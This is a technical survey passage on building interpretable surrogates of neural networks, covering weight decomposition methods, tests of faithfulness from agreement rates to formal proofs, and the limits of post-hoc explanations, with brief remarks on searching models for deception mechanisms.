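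If a part does a single job, editing it should change one behavior and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues found a part that was active mainly on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They changed its write direction to favor the letter "o", so that the model would turn emoticons into surprised faces.

The edit worked, but conventional fine-tuning with a small adapter and 947 examples made the same change with fewer side effects, both near emoticons and in text generally. An adapter trained on only 10 examples had fewer side effects than the manual edit near emoticons but more elsewhere. Manual editing may therefore be most useful when examples are scarce. The researchers chose emoticons because the model had several parts devoted to them, so other behaviors may be harder to edit. *Exploration fine tuning with parameter decomposition* proposes a compromise in which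 training can only rescale a few existing parts.

### Factoring a matrix into two sparse ones

*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) drops the requirement that the parts sum exactly to the original weights, so that the process takes much less computation. It approximates a weight matrix *W* with the product of two matrices, *A* and *B*, that are mostly zeros. Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a rank-one unit. A unit with three inputs and four outputs has seven connections.

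To choose the factors, the method (SWD) minimizes the error on a sample of the activations *h* that the matrix normally receives, with at most *K* nonzero entries in total:

$$\min_{A,B}\ \mathbb{E}_h\,\|hW-hAB\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|A\|_0+\|B\|_0\le K.$$

It improves *A* while holding *B* fixed, then improves *B* while holding *A* fixed, setting the smallest entries to zero each time. Unlike VPD, it doesn't train a network to predict which units are needed for a given input. Researchers rank the units afterward by their effect on a chosen task.

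The first test replaced one MLP matrix in GPT-2. SWD came close to the original model's loss after a few thousand tokens of sample text, while the competing methods needed around a million. On four tasks, its circuits also needed fewer connections than circuits from transcoders or a modified version of VPD. The circuit comparison leaves out the original VPD because it never matched the other methods' loss in this test.

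Counting connections also favors SWD. A rank-one part of this matrix with no zeros has 3,840 connections. In another experiment, SWD had about 768 units for each matrix of this size. If it had as many here, halving the original number of nonzero entries would leave about 1,500 connections per unit, so SWD would have fewer connections even if it needed just as many units. Yan and colleagues report that it also needed fewer units, which is stronger evidence that the units suit the tasks. But a unit with 1,500 connections is still hard for a person to trace.

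They found similar results in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters and in Qwen3.5-27B. They replaced only one matrix in each model, so the results don't show that SWD works for a whole model of that size.

They replaced all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2. The errors built up across layers, so they trained the nonzero entries to predict text while keeping the zeros fixed. The table compares the results with those of a model trained to be sparse from the start. All three versions have about 26.8 million nonzero weights in these matrices.

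| Version | Text used | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| SWD | 4.2 million tokens | 3.90 |
| SWD after further training | 20.6 million tokens | 3.44 |
| Sparse from the start | 2.88 billion tokens | 3.45 |

SWD matched the sparse model using 0.7% as much text, which supports the researchers' claim that it needs less than 1% of the data. That figure excludes the text originally used to train GPT-2, which is fair if the goal is to explain an existing network, but not if it is to decide which kind of network to train. The further training also aimed to predict text rather than match GPT-2, so it may have changed the computation.

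Approximating a network's weights more closely doesn't always preserve its behavior better. One version of SWD uses no sample text and only makes *AB* as close to *W* as possible. At 75% sparsity, its relative error in the weights was 0.366, compared with 0.415 for the version that used activations. The version that used activations still predicted text better, because its errors fell mostly in directions that the model's activations rarely take.

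### What an exact sum guarantees

An exact sum guarantees very little by itself. Bushnaq and colleagues show this with an artificial split that has one part for each training example. Each part produces the right output on its own example and counts as unneeded everywhere else. A final part makes the total equal the original weights. Each input needs only one part, but the parts are just a lookup table. VPD's leftover matrix would make the sum exact even if all the other parts were random.

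Their case for VPD therefore rests mainly on the third demand. The lookup table fails it, because restoring parts invented for other examples would ruin the output. If the demand holds, explanations of separate inputs can also be combined, since the parts needed for one input won't interfere with the output on another. They also argue that every combination of parts is a possible set of weights for the original architecture, whereas a transcoder is wider than the layer it replaces and can compute things the layer couldn't.

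Even with all four demands, a decomposition can leave out a real mechanism when two mechanisms do the same job, as *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) points out. Suppose each of two mechanisms adds 10 to the score that makes an attention head attend to a particular word. Either one is enough to give that word nearly all the attention, so removing one barely changes the output. The pressure to use few parts then favors counting one mechanism as needed and leaving the other in the leftover. The adversary can't expose the omission because the mechanism counted as needed always stays in place. In a toy model with deliberate redundancy, the decomposition missed many attention parts in this way. The paper also reports preliminary signs of the problem in a decomposition for CSS code, but not in one for code that uses the Python libraries numpy and pandas.

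A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* worries that VPD relies on each part mattering for only a few tokens, while mechanisms such as those behind deception might be active much more often. VPD can find parts that are almost always in use, such as the pair behind the previous-token behavior, which was active on more than 96% of tokens. But its penalties favor rarely used parts, and no one has tested whether it would find a mechanism like the one the commenter describes.

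The parts also don't form an algorithm. Researchers can draw attribution graphs of VPD's parts, but no one could calculate the output from such a graph alone, because that would require knowing how the parts combine inside the network's nonlinear units. Bushnaq and colleagues have only begun to study this, and they have no general measure of how simple a part is.

It is also unclear how much robustness to the adversary is enough. They suggest deciding which parts someone might realistically remove to understand or edit the model, and on which texts, and then requiring robustness to those removals. For example, a builder who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology should remove the relevant parts and check that its outputs on other subjects stay the same.

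## Testing whether the surrogate is faithful

Any of these methods can produce a surrogate that looks convincing but doesn't match the original network, so the builder has to test the result. The table lists the main tests, roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Test | What can go unnoticed |
|---|---|
| Agreement on held-out data | Rare disagreements, and agreement that any competent model would show |
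| Agreement by subgroup | Disagreements in groups that nobody thought to separate |
| Agreement on systematically shifted data | Disagreements under other kinds of shift |
| Search for disagreements | Disagreements that the search method is poor at finding |
| Matched interventions on internal parts | Differences in parts or inputs that nobody tested |
| Formal proof | Anything outside the property and the region proved |

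The order is only approximate, since a claim about mechanism needs matched interventions even if a proof covers the outputs.

### Measuring agreement on held-out data

The simplest test compares the two models on inputs not used to fit, simplify, or select the surrogate. Results in *Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) show how much this matters. Their tool uses decision trees to find rules that link a network's activations to its behavior. They applied it to CLIP, which matches images with captions, to predict when CLIP would classify a picture correctly. The tree could choose among 263,168 activations but had fewer than 500 images to learn from.

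Both reported rules were right about every training image they covered, but on new images they did almost no better than chance. The rule for correct classifications was right 67% of the time and the rule for mistakes 36%. The published figures imply that CLIP classified 100 of the 149 test images correctly, so random guessing would have been right 67% and 33% of the time, respectively.

The agreement rate, the share of cases on which the two models give the same answer, needs a similar comparison with chance. Suppose a network that screens for a disease answers "healthy" 95% of the time, and an unrelated classifier does too. Both answer "healthy" in 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of cases and both answer "ill" in 0.25%, so they agree on 90.5% of cases by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

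$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

where *pₒ* is the observed agreement and *pₑ* the agreement expected by chance. If a surrogate that also answers "healthy" 95% of the time agrees with the network on 95% of cases, its kappa is (0.95 − 0.905)/(1 − 0.905), or about 0.47. It reproduces only half of the network's "ill" answers, which are probably the ones that matter most.

Kappa doesn't correct for agreement that comes from both models being right, so the builder still needs the agreement rate on the network's mistakes or a surrogate fitted to another network for comparison.

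The size of a test set limits how small a disagreement rate it can rule out. If a builder tests 3,000 random cases and finds no disagreement, the true disagreement rate could still be as high as about 0.1% at 95% confidence, because (1 − 0.001)³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At that rate, a network that handles a million inputs a day could disagree with its surrogate about 1,000 times a day. In general, the upper limit is about 3/*n* for *n* cases. This calculation assumes that the cases are independent, which 3,000 words from 30 documents are not.

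### KL divergence and loss recovered

The agreement rate ignores probabilities. If the network gives "ill" a probability of 0.51 and the surrogate gives it 0.49, they disagree. If the network gives it 0.99 and the surrogate 0.51, they agree. KL divergence compares the full distributions, but it has problems of its own:

- An average can hide rare failures. A mean KL divergence of 0.05 could come from a small difference on every input, or from a divergence of 5 on one input in 100 and none on the rest.
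- It becomes infinite if the surrogate gives zero probability to an answer that the network considers possible, which easily happens with rules and small trees. The Jensen–Shannon divergence avoids this by comparing each distribution with the average of the two, and never exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69.
- It has no natural scale. A builder can provide one by reporting the divergence of a constant prediction and of a second network trained in the same way.

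For a component surrogate, researchers often report the share of loss recovered. They measure the original model's loss, its loss with the component ablated, and its loss with the surrogate in the component's place:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{surrogate}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}.$$

The percentage of loss recovered depends heavily on the ablation, and a more destructive ablation makes the surrogate look better. Suppose the original model's loss is 3.0 and the surrogate's is 3.35. If setting the component to zero raises the loss to 10, the surrogate recovers 95%. If replacing the component with its average output raises the loss only to 4, the same surrogate recovers 65%. A surrogate can also recover 100% while making different mistakes from the original model.

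### Checking subgroups

A surrogate can agree with the network on 98% of patients and still disagree about every patient under 18, if those patients make up 2% of the data. A random sample of 3,000 patients would include only about 60 of them. Even if the models agreed on all 60, the disagreement rate in that group could still be about 5%. The builder should deliberately include more patients from small groups than a random sample would.

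Useful groups include one for each answer the network can give, cases near a decision boundary, and cases the network gets wrong. A builder who checks many groups should retest the worst ones on fresh data, since one group in 20 can look unusually bad by chance.

### A surrogate that fits only familiar inputs

Held-out data usually resembles the data used to build the surrogate. If the two inputs are always equal in both datasets, an additive surrogate for x₁ + x₂ + x₁x₂ can pass every held-out test but fail as soon as the inputs differ. The builder should therefore also test the surrogate on systematically different inputs, such as ones that are longer, more deeply nested or from another source.

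Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, ran the main study of this problem. They trained two-layer transformers on sequences of correctly nested brackets, with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of ten. The models had to predict closing brackets at least ten positions away from the matching opening bracket. The researchers tested them on three kinds of sequence:

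- Familiar structures, which repeat a pattern of opening and closing brackets from the training data but use different bracket types. For example, "([])" and "{()}" have the same structure.
- Unseen structures, which stay within the training depth.
- Deeper nesting than the models saw in training.

The original models were perfect on familiar structures, nearly perfect on unseen ones and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting. They seemed to work much like a known handwritten algorithm. The first layer calculates the depth at each position, and the second uses that depth to find the most recent bracket still open.

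The researchers simplified the second layer's attention in three ways. The first used SVD to keep only the directions in which the layer's query and key vectors varied most. The second used k-means to replace each vector with the center of its cluster. They fitted both to 1,000 training sequences. The third, one-hot attention, needed no data and gave all the attention to the highest-scoring position.

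The SVD version, which kept four of the 32 dimensions, made the same predictions as the original on nearly 100% of familiar structures. On unseen structures, it often differed from the original, which was still almost always right. Clustering produced similar gaps. Someone who relied on either version would have underestimated how well the transformer handles new sequences.

One-hot attention matched the original transformer well on familiar and unseen structures but not on deeper nesting, where it was slightly more accurate. Someone who relied on it would have overestimated the transformer's accuracy on deeper nesting. A surrogate can therefore be faithful on one kind of shifted data but not another.

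### Why the gaps arise

The query and key vectors strongly encode whether the depth is odd or even, which is useful because matching brackets always have an even number of brackets between them. The SVD and clustering versions kept this coarse feature but lost some of the finer detail needed to tell, say, depth 4 from depth 6. When they attended to the wrong place, it was usually an even number of positions from the right one. The coarse feature was enough for the familiar sequences, none of which had more than 30 brackets.

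The sample used for the simplification also had no sequences deeper than ten, so SVD could discard directions that the model uses only at greater depths. An eight-dimensional version did poorly at depths 11 and 12, where the original often succeeded. Adding deeper sequences to the sample might help, but Friedman and colleagues point out that a feature can account for little of the variation and still be important. SVD would drop such a feature even if the sample contained it.

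One-hot attention did better on deeper nesting for a different reason. At these depths, the original sometimes gave the right bracket the most attention but gave other brackets enough to produce a wrong answer. In these cases, one-hot attention put all the attention on the right bracket.

An ordinary held-out sample would have exposed the gap on unseen structures. When the researchers tested new sequences drawn in the same way as the training data, the results were almost the same as for long sequences with unseen structures, because nearly every new sequence has a new structure. The results on deeper nesting are better evidence that a builder needs to test on shifted data, since ordinary samples contain no sequences nested that deeply.

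### Milder gaps in computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the SVD test on four-layer transformers trained to predict the next character in Java functions, simplifying one attention head at a time. When the original model was right, the simplified version matched it more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. This gap was statistically significant but smaller than the one for brackets, and there was no clear gap on Java code with deeper nesting. In an experiment with written commands, they also found no clear gap when a familiar verb appeared in new combinations.

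The gap in the code experiment varied with the type of character, and an average over all characters would have hidden most of this variation. The gap was small for spaces and Java keywords, which a model can often predict from nearby text, and larger for closing brackets and names that had appeared earlier in the function. One head seemed to copy such names. When the researchers reduced its vectors from 64 dimensions to 16, its predictions for repeated names matched the original's 75% of the time on Java and as little as 61% on the other languages.

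The researchers used small models and simplified only one component at a time. They expect that simplifying a whole circuit could produce larger gaps.

### Searching for disagreements

If two models disagree on one input in a million, a random sample of 3,000 has a 0.3% chance of including such an input. A directed search can be much more likely to find one. The builder starts from an ordinary input, makes small changes, keeps those that push the two models' outputs further apart, and repeats. If both models have gradients, the gradients show which changes to try. A tree has none, but its output changes only at its thresholds, so the builder can compare it with the network just above and below each threshold.

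Weiss and colleagues used another kind of directed search to find counterexamples to their automata. The builder should check that any input found this way could occur in practice. Failing to find a counterexample is much weaker evidence that the surrogate is faithful than finding one is that it isn't, because a longer search might succeed, as it did for the adversary that removed parts of a decomposed language model.

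Ladner and Althoff (2026), in *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability*, searched for inputs on which transcoders and sparse autoencoders fail to match GPT-2. Starting from ordinary sentences, they searched a region that covers variations such as synonyms for the largest error in any single number of the surrogate's output. The errors they found were larger in later layers, and larger for transcoders than for sparse autoencoders.

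They also tested whether the surrogates' most active features stay the same when a sentence is reworded. They compared the top 20 features before and after rewording, dividing the number of features in both lists by the number in at least one. After a one-word change, this overlap averaged 0.79 across GPT-2's layers for transcoders and 0.37 for sparse autoencoders, or roughly 18 and 11 shared features out of 20.

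A faithful surrogate should change when the network does, and GPT-2 itself predicted a different next word after 21% of the one-word changes. A change in features therefore doesn't necessarily mean the surrogate has failed. The measured error between the surrogate and the layer it replaces is better evidence of infidelity than the change in features.

### Matched interventions

The most common test of mechanistic faithfulness is the interchange intervention, which Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2020. Researchers run the network and the surrogate on a source input, record the value of the matching internal part in each, and insert that value into the same model while it runs on a base input.

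Suppose a network adds three numbers, and its surrogate adds the first two and then the third. The builder believes that a certain group of the network's units holds the first sum. With a base of (1, 2, 3) and a source of (4, 0, 7), the surrogate's first sum changes from 3 to 4, so its answer changes from 6 to 4 + 3 = 7. The builder makes the same swap in the network. The result depends on what the units really hold:

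| What the units hold | Network's answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| First number + second number | 7 |
| Second number + third number | 8 |
| First number only | 9 |
| Nothing the network uses | 6 |

Only an output of 7 supports the surrogate. Without the swap, all four networks would output 6, so comparing their outputs could not distinguish them.

The choice of source matters. With a source of (2, 1, 9), the first sum is still 3 and the surrogate predicts no change, so even units that the network ignores would pass the test.

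Setting units to zero may give them a value they never normally take. Swapping in a recorded value avoids this problem, and *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that using only values the model produces may be more natural for neural networks. Even so, combining a recorded value with the rest of the base run may create a state that never occurs naturally.

Researchers usually report interchange intervention accuracy, which *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) defines as the proportion of matched swaps that give the same output in both models. When the models output probabilities, the KL divergence between their outputs after the same swap is a more sensitive measure. *CAuSE* (2025) uses this divergence as a training loss to make one model's internal steps match another's.

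Interchange accuracy needs a baseline too. If only 20% of the swaps change the surrogate's answer, a group of unused units will score 80%, provided the two models normally agree. The builder should report the score separately for swaps that change the surrogate's answer.

The builder also rarely knows in advance which units to swap, and the value may be spread across many neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) covers the second case with distributed interchange interventions. A builder who tries hundreds of possible locations may find one that scores well by chance. They should choose the location using one set of input pairs, measure the score on another, and repeat the search on an untrained network for comparison.

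*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) defines a full match as one where matched swaps have the same effect for every possible pair of base and source inputs. A thousand inputs give a million pairs, so researchers normally test a sample. A high score supports the match on the pairs tested but doesn't by itself establish an exact match (*PLOT*, 2026). The hybrid passes between dense and sparse models test the match more broadly because they swap a whole layer's activations at once.

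### Proving that rules hold

A formal proof can cover infinitely many inputs, but the computation required grows quickly. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) shows that deciding whether a set of extracted rules holds for a ReLU network is co-NP-complete. A counterexample can be confirmed quickly, but no known method can always rule out counterexamples in a reasonable time.

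The proof uses a standard kind of logic puzzle that is hard to solve in general. For any such puzzle, Wurm constructs a small network that outputs 1 if its inputs solve the puzzle and less than 1 otherwise. The rule "the output is always below 1" holds only if the puzzle has no solution. A method that could quickly check every rule could therefore quickly solve every such puzzle. This is a worst-case result, and many rules are easy to check.

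Wurm also shows that it is hard to tell whether a set of rules contradicts itself or determines the output for every input. For a network with numerical outputs, no finite set of ordinary if-then rules can determine the output everywhere unless the network always gives the same output. Each rule only limits the output to a range, so wherever the output varies, a slightly different network can satisfy the same rules. The exact trees described earlier avoid this problem because their leaves hold functions of the inputs.

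Gopinath and colleagues check their rules with a program called Marabou. They tested it on a small network that recognizes handwritten digits, with two convolutional layers followed by layers of 32 and 10 neurons. Marabou proved a rule for the digit 5 in 15 seconds. But this rule uses the ten-neuron layer, which appears to be the output layer. If so, the rule establishes little more than that the network outputs "5" when the score for 5 is high and the other scores are low.

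A rule for the digit 2 used the 32-neuron layer. Marabou proved that inputs covered by the rule are never classified as 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 or 9, but timed out on 0, 1 and 3. The whole process took 20 minutes.

Both proofs cover only the range of values found in the training images that satisfied the rule. If a proof fails, the tool tries again with a smaller range, and eventually with a single image, where success is certain. Saying that a rule "was proved" therefore means little unless the builder also reports the range.

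### Proving that two models agree

Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026), in *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, use a verifier to prove that the outputs of a circuit and its network never differ by more than a set tolerance. To do this, they join the two into one larger network that sends the same input to both. The proof covers every small change to the pixels of chosen images.

They compared these circuits with ones tested only on sampled inputs. The table shows how often the circuits tested on samples stayed within the tolerance throughout the region.

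| Images | Sampled circuits that passed | Average time to find a certified circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday objects (CIFAR-10) | 46.5% | 50 minutes |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 19.2% | 10 minutes |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 27.6% | 17 minutes |
| Aircraft taxiing (TaxiNet) | 9.5% | 3 minutes |

All the certified circuits passed, and they were only slightly larger on average. Finding a sampled circuit took less than a second. Hadad and colleagues also tested circuits found by fixing the rest of the network at zero or at its average activations. Only 33% to 63% of these stayed within the tolerance when the fixed values could vary over the range the network can produce.

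Ladner and Althoff apply a similar method to single layers of GPT-2. Their search for large errors gives a lower limit on the worst error in a region, and a verifier gives an upper limit. Training a sparse autoencoder with the verifier in mind reduced the upper limit by about 90%. They can't yet combine these results into a proof for the whole model, because the regions they can verify are too small to contain every output the previous layer might produce. For one layer, the region would have to be about five times larger.

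### Using an explanation to shorten a proof

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, use proofs to grade an explanation of how a network works. They trained 151 one-layer transformers, each with a single attention head and no MLP layer, to find the largest of four numbers from 0 to 63. The head attends more to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copies what it attends to.

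There are about 16.8 million possible lists, few enough to check every one. The researchers also wrote shorter proofs that relied on their explanation:

| Proof | Approximate number of operations | Average accuracy proved |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on every list | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Analyze the paths through the network separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Also use simplified descriptions of what the paths do | 2 million | 70.2% |

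The 95.3% proof is shorter because it only needs to check lists with at most three different numbers. If the network is right about all the relevant lists of this kind, it must also be right about the original list.

Each short proof assumes worst-case values for whatever the explanation leaves out. A more faithful explanation leaves out less, so it should give a higher guaranteed accuracy for a proof of the same length. Gross and colleagues found this pattern across their models. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the approach as a way to assess any mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it. The proofs guarantee the original network's accuracy, but they don't show that a surrogate matches the network on every input.

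The main obstacle is that worst-case errors build up. When the researchers simplified each matrix behind the attention scores separately, the combined error bound was orders of magnitude larger than the true error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. More layers would give errors more opportunities to combine. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) reports a formal proof for an MLP layer in a network that does modular addition, but that network is also small and has a single, precisely defined task.

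These results indicate where formal proof currently stops being feasible. Gross and colleagues could check every input for lists of four numbers but not five, because there are more than a billion lists of five. Verifiers can handle small image classifiers in minutes or hours, but only near chosen images, and checking even a rule about 32 neurons can time out. For language models, verifiers can handle single layers over small regions but not a whole model.

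### What to report

Someone who publishes or hands over a surrogate should report:

- which version of the network it copies, which part it replaces, and whether the claim concerns outputs or mechanism
- how they chose the inputs for fitting and testing, and whether they tested the final surrogate after all simplification
- the number of independent test cases, the agreement rate with its margin of error, and the agreement expected by chance
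- agreement on the network's mistakes, and the agreement of a comparison surrogate fitted to another network or to the true labels
- the worst subgroup and its size
- each kind of shifted data, with the network's own accuracy on it
- how they searched for disagreements, for how long, and the worst one they found
- for interventions, how they chose the matching parts, how many swaps should have changed the answer, and how often the network changed as predicted
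- for loss recovered, the type of ablation and the original, ablated and surrogate losses
- for proofs, the exact property, the region covered, and any checks that timed out

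## What a faithful-looking surrogate can still get wrong

Suppose a bank's network approves or refuses loans according to the applicant's postcode. Richer applicants tend to live in the approved postcodes, so a surrogate that approves everyone above a certain income makes the same decision in 98% of cases. Its fidelity is therefore 98%, even though the network doesn't use income at all. A refused applicant who read the surrogate might spend a year trying to earn more, when only moving house would change the network's decision.

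### Right answers for the wrong reasons

The only evidence against the income rule is in the other 2% of cases, where income and postcode point to different decisions and the network's decision always matches the postcode rule. A builder can create more of these cases by changing the postcode on real applications but not the income. But only a builder who already suspects postcode would think to do this. One who had left postcode out of the surrogate's inputs would see a 2% error and might dismiss it as noise.

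A penalty on size may make the fitting favor the wrong rule. If the network uses postcode, the penalty still favors income, because an income rule needs one threshold, while a postcode rule might need a list of hundreds of postcodes.

When inputs are correlated, many different surrogates can have nearly the same fidelity. Suppose a network outputs x₁ and ignores x₂, both inputs have variance 1, and their correlation is 0.98. A surrogate of the form (1 − *t*)x₁ + *t*x₂ leaves 0.04*t*² of the variance unexplained. It explains 99% of the variance if it weights the two inputs equally, and still explains 96% if it uses only x₂.

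Barez and colleagues leave open whether researchers should accept several descriptions of the same behavior as valid or expect to find just one. An experiment can often settle the question for inputs, because researchers can change x₂ alone and see whether the network's output changes. The question is harder to settle for internal mechanisms, because researchers first have to work out which parts of the two models correspond.

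This problem underlies a dispute about COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS, found that the model depended on race even after accounting for age and criminal history, and accused COMPAS of depending on race too. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, objects that COMPAS appears to be nonlinear and may not depend on race except through age and criminal history. If the effect of age is nonlinear and age is correlated with race, the linear model's race term can pick up some of the age effect that a straight line misses. COMPAS's formula is secret, so it may still depend on race beyond age and criminal history, but the linear model can't establish that it does. Rudin suggests calling such models "summaries of predictions"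 or "trends" instead of explanations.

### Rare decisions

A surrogate that agrees with its network 99.9% of the time still leaves about 1,000 in every million decisions unexplained. The agreement rate weights these decisions equally, no matter how serious their consequences are.

The few inputs on which a surrogate and the original model disagree may well include the original's dangerous failures. Developers tend to find and fix frequent failures, so the remaining ones are usually rare. If a chatbot gives dangerous instructions in one conversation in 10,000, a surrogate that never does so can still match it in 99.99% of conversations.

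Simplification also tends to remove rare behavior first. A rule that covers 0.01% of inputs can reduce a surrogate's error rate by at most 0.01 percentage points, so fitting will drop the rule if the penalty for adding it is larger than that. A failure that is rare in testing may also become more common in use. If users find and share a prompt that causes it, the surrogate's fidelity in use will fall even though neither model has changed.

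Wang describes a similar pattern in distilled students, which can preserve the teacher's typical behavior but distort its behavior where reliability is most in doubt. For example, a student might refuse requests in the same way as its teacher and get the same overall safety score, but be easier to trick.

### Claims that something is absent

Barez and colleagues use the term "proxy fidelity problem" for the difficulty of knowing whether an interpretable surrogate has learned a network's mechanisms or only its behavior. The surrogate might be missing one of the network's circuits or contain an extra one.

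A circuit that exists only in the surrogate is easier to detect than one the surrogate has missed. Researchers who find a circuit in the surrogate can intervene on the matching part of the network and see whether its behavior changes as predicted. If they search the surrogate for a mechanism such as deception and find nothing, they have nothing to intervene on. Barez and colleagues consider an empty search far from a useful guarantee when safety is at stake.

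A search that finds nothing is more reassuring if it was likely to find the problem had there been one. Suppose researchers think there is a 10% chance that a network has a mechanism for deception. If searching the surrogate would reveal an existing mechanism 70% of the time, finding nothing lowers the chance to 0.03/0.93, or about 3%. If the search would reveal it 20% of the time, the chance falls only to about 8%.

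A fidelity score doesn't measure how often the search for a surrogate finds the mechanism the network uses. Researchers could estimate this rate by training networks to have a known mechanism, converting them in the same way, and counting how often the search finds it. The estimate might be too high, though, because a planted mechanism could be easier to find than one that arose in ordinary training.

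Barez and colleagues suggest making surrogates more trustworthy by using interchange interventions, both to test whether a surrogate's features match the network's internal parts and to train surrogates that match better. However, these tests cover only the parts that researchers have matched, so they don't cover a mechanism that is missing from the surrogate.

Another approach is to develop a theory that limits how much two models' internal computations can differ for a given reconstruction error. Matching outputs alone can't provide such a limit, so the theory would probably have to use errors measured inside the network, such as at each layer.

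### Whether to trust an imperfect explanation

Rudin argues against using surrogates to explain black boxes for high-stakes decisions. A surrogate that agrees with a network 90% of the time misrepresents it the other 10%. Someone reading the explanation of a single decision doesn't know whether that decision is in the 10%, so they can't trust the explanation or the network. A surrogate with perfect fidelity would remove this doubt, but it could then replace the network.

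Rudin therefore recommends training an interpretable model from the start. A model with three rules about age and past crimes predicts new arrests as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors.

A user can address part of this argument by first checking, as Wood-Doughty and colleagues recommend, that the two models agree on the decision in question. But agreement doesn't establish that the reasons match. The income rule agrees with the bank's network about most refused applicants and gives all of them the wrong reason. Rudin considers wrong reasons the more important problem.

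A perfect surrogate can replace the original network for someone who only needs its decisions, but a researcher who wants to know how the network works still has to study the network itself. Rudin's evidence that interpretable models can match black boxes is strongest for data with meaningful features, such as age. Language models have no comparably efficient interpretable alternative, because weight-sparse transformers need far more computation than dense models of similar ability.

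Researchers can also learn from a surrogate without trusting it. They can treat what it suggests as a hypothesis to test on the original model, as Bastani and colleagues did with their diabetes model. *Learning from learning machines* (2021) proposes using surrogates in science to form testable hypotheses, including ones about the processes that produced the data.

Claims about the world need more evidence than claims about the network. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, point out that scientists usually check whether a model predicts outcomes correctly and whether an explanation describes the model correctly. Even perfect results on both checks don't establish that the model works the way the world does. A network might predict loan defaults perfectly from postcodes, and a surrogate might correctly show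 that it uses them, but living in a particular postcode might still not cause anyone to default. Oh and Jin would treat such a finding as a candidate explanation only if it fits existing theory, agrees with evidence from systems scientists already understand, or leads to a testable claim.

Surrogates could also help an auditor who cannot replace the system, such as a regulator investigating a lender. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (2022) argues that auditors would usually do better to test the decisions directly. In the loan example, the regulator could submit pairs of applications that differ only in postcode and count how often the two decisions differ. A surrogate could still help the regulator decide what to test, but the regulator should build it independently, because a company that chooses a surrogate that looks acceptable can hide what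 its model relies on. Popoola and Sheppard (2026) discuss this risk in *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*.

### Whether surrogates help people predict a model

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025), in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, argue that an approximate explanation can still help doctors understand what a system does, for instance by helping them predict how changing the input would affect the output. They add that we rely on human experts whose explanations often don't match how they reached their judgments.

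*The Pragmatic Turn in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2020) compares surrogates to scientific models, which help us understand things indirectly. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a physicist who ignores friction usually knows when that will cause trouble, while the builder of a surrogate knows only how it performed on the inputs tested. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) therefore calls for careful limits on how such explanations are used and for systematic testing.

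Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, tested whether surrogates improve people's predictions of a model's answers. The model was a version of BERT that classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake. They trained a linear student model on BERT's answers to about 13,700 other reviews, and it agreed with BERT on 88.2% of them. Participants guessed BERT's answer to a review, then tried to reverse that answer by editing the review without changing the experience it described. They saw explanations only during practice rounds.

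| Explanation shown in practice | Correct guesses about BERT | BERT's answers reversed in test rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.1% | 12.4% |
| LIME | 56.4% | 7.7% |
| Student's word weights | 60.5% | 21.3% |
| Student's word weights and strongest words | 55.7% | 31.6% |

None of the explanations significantly improved participants' guesses about BERT's answers. The student did help them change those answers, but the improvement was statistically significant only when they also saw a list of the student's 20 strongest words for each answer. Participants apparently learned which words mattered to BERT but not how to combine them into a prediction. The guessing results may understate any benefit because they include early practice rounds, before participants had seen many explanations.

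Low fidelity can't fully explain the poor guesses. Other participants predicted a linear model's outputs after seeing its word weights, which are a perfectly faithful explanation. They guessed correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for those who saw no weights. Few people can add up the weights of a hundred words in their heads. Arora and colleagues also describe an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues (2021) in which participants could predict the outputs of a linear model with two features but not one with eight.

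Surrogates may be more useful when there are fewer features. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, asked 32 students to predict a network's answers before and after seeing explanations. LIME raised accuracy by 11 points on a table of personal data used to predict income, but by 1 point on film reviews. The 11-point gain was the only statistically significant one among ten combinations of method and data set. If none of the methods worked and the comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 13% chance of at least one result this strong.

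In *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) varied the quality of explanations directly. They showed 200 people jagged curves and asked them to predict how a simulated classifier would label each one. The label depended on whether one short, highlighted stretch contained a peak or a valley. For some participants, the researchers moved the highlight so that it only partly covered that stretch.

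| Overlap with the right place | Average accuracy (guessing gives 50%) |
|---|---|
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

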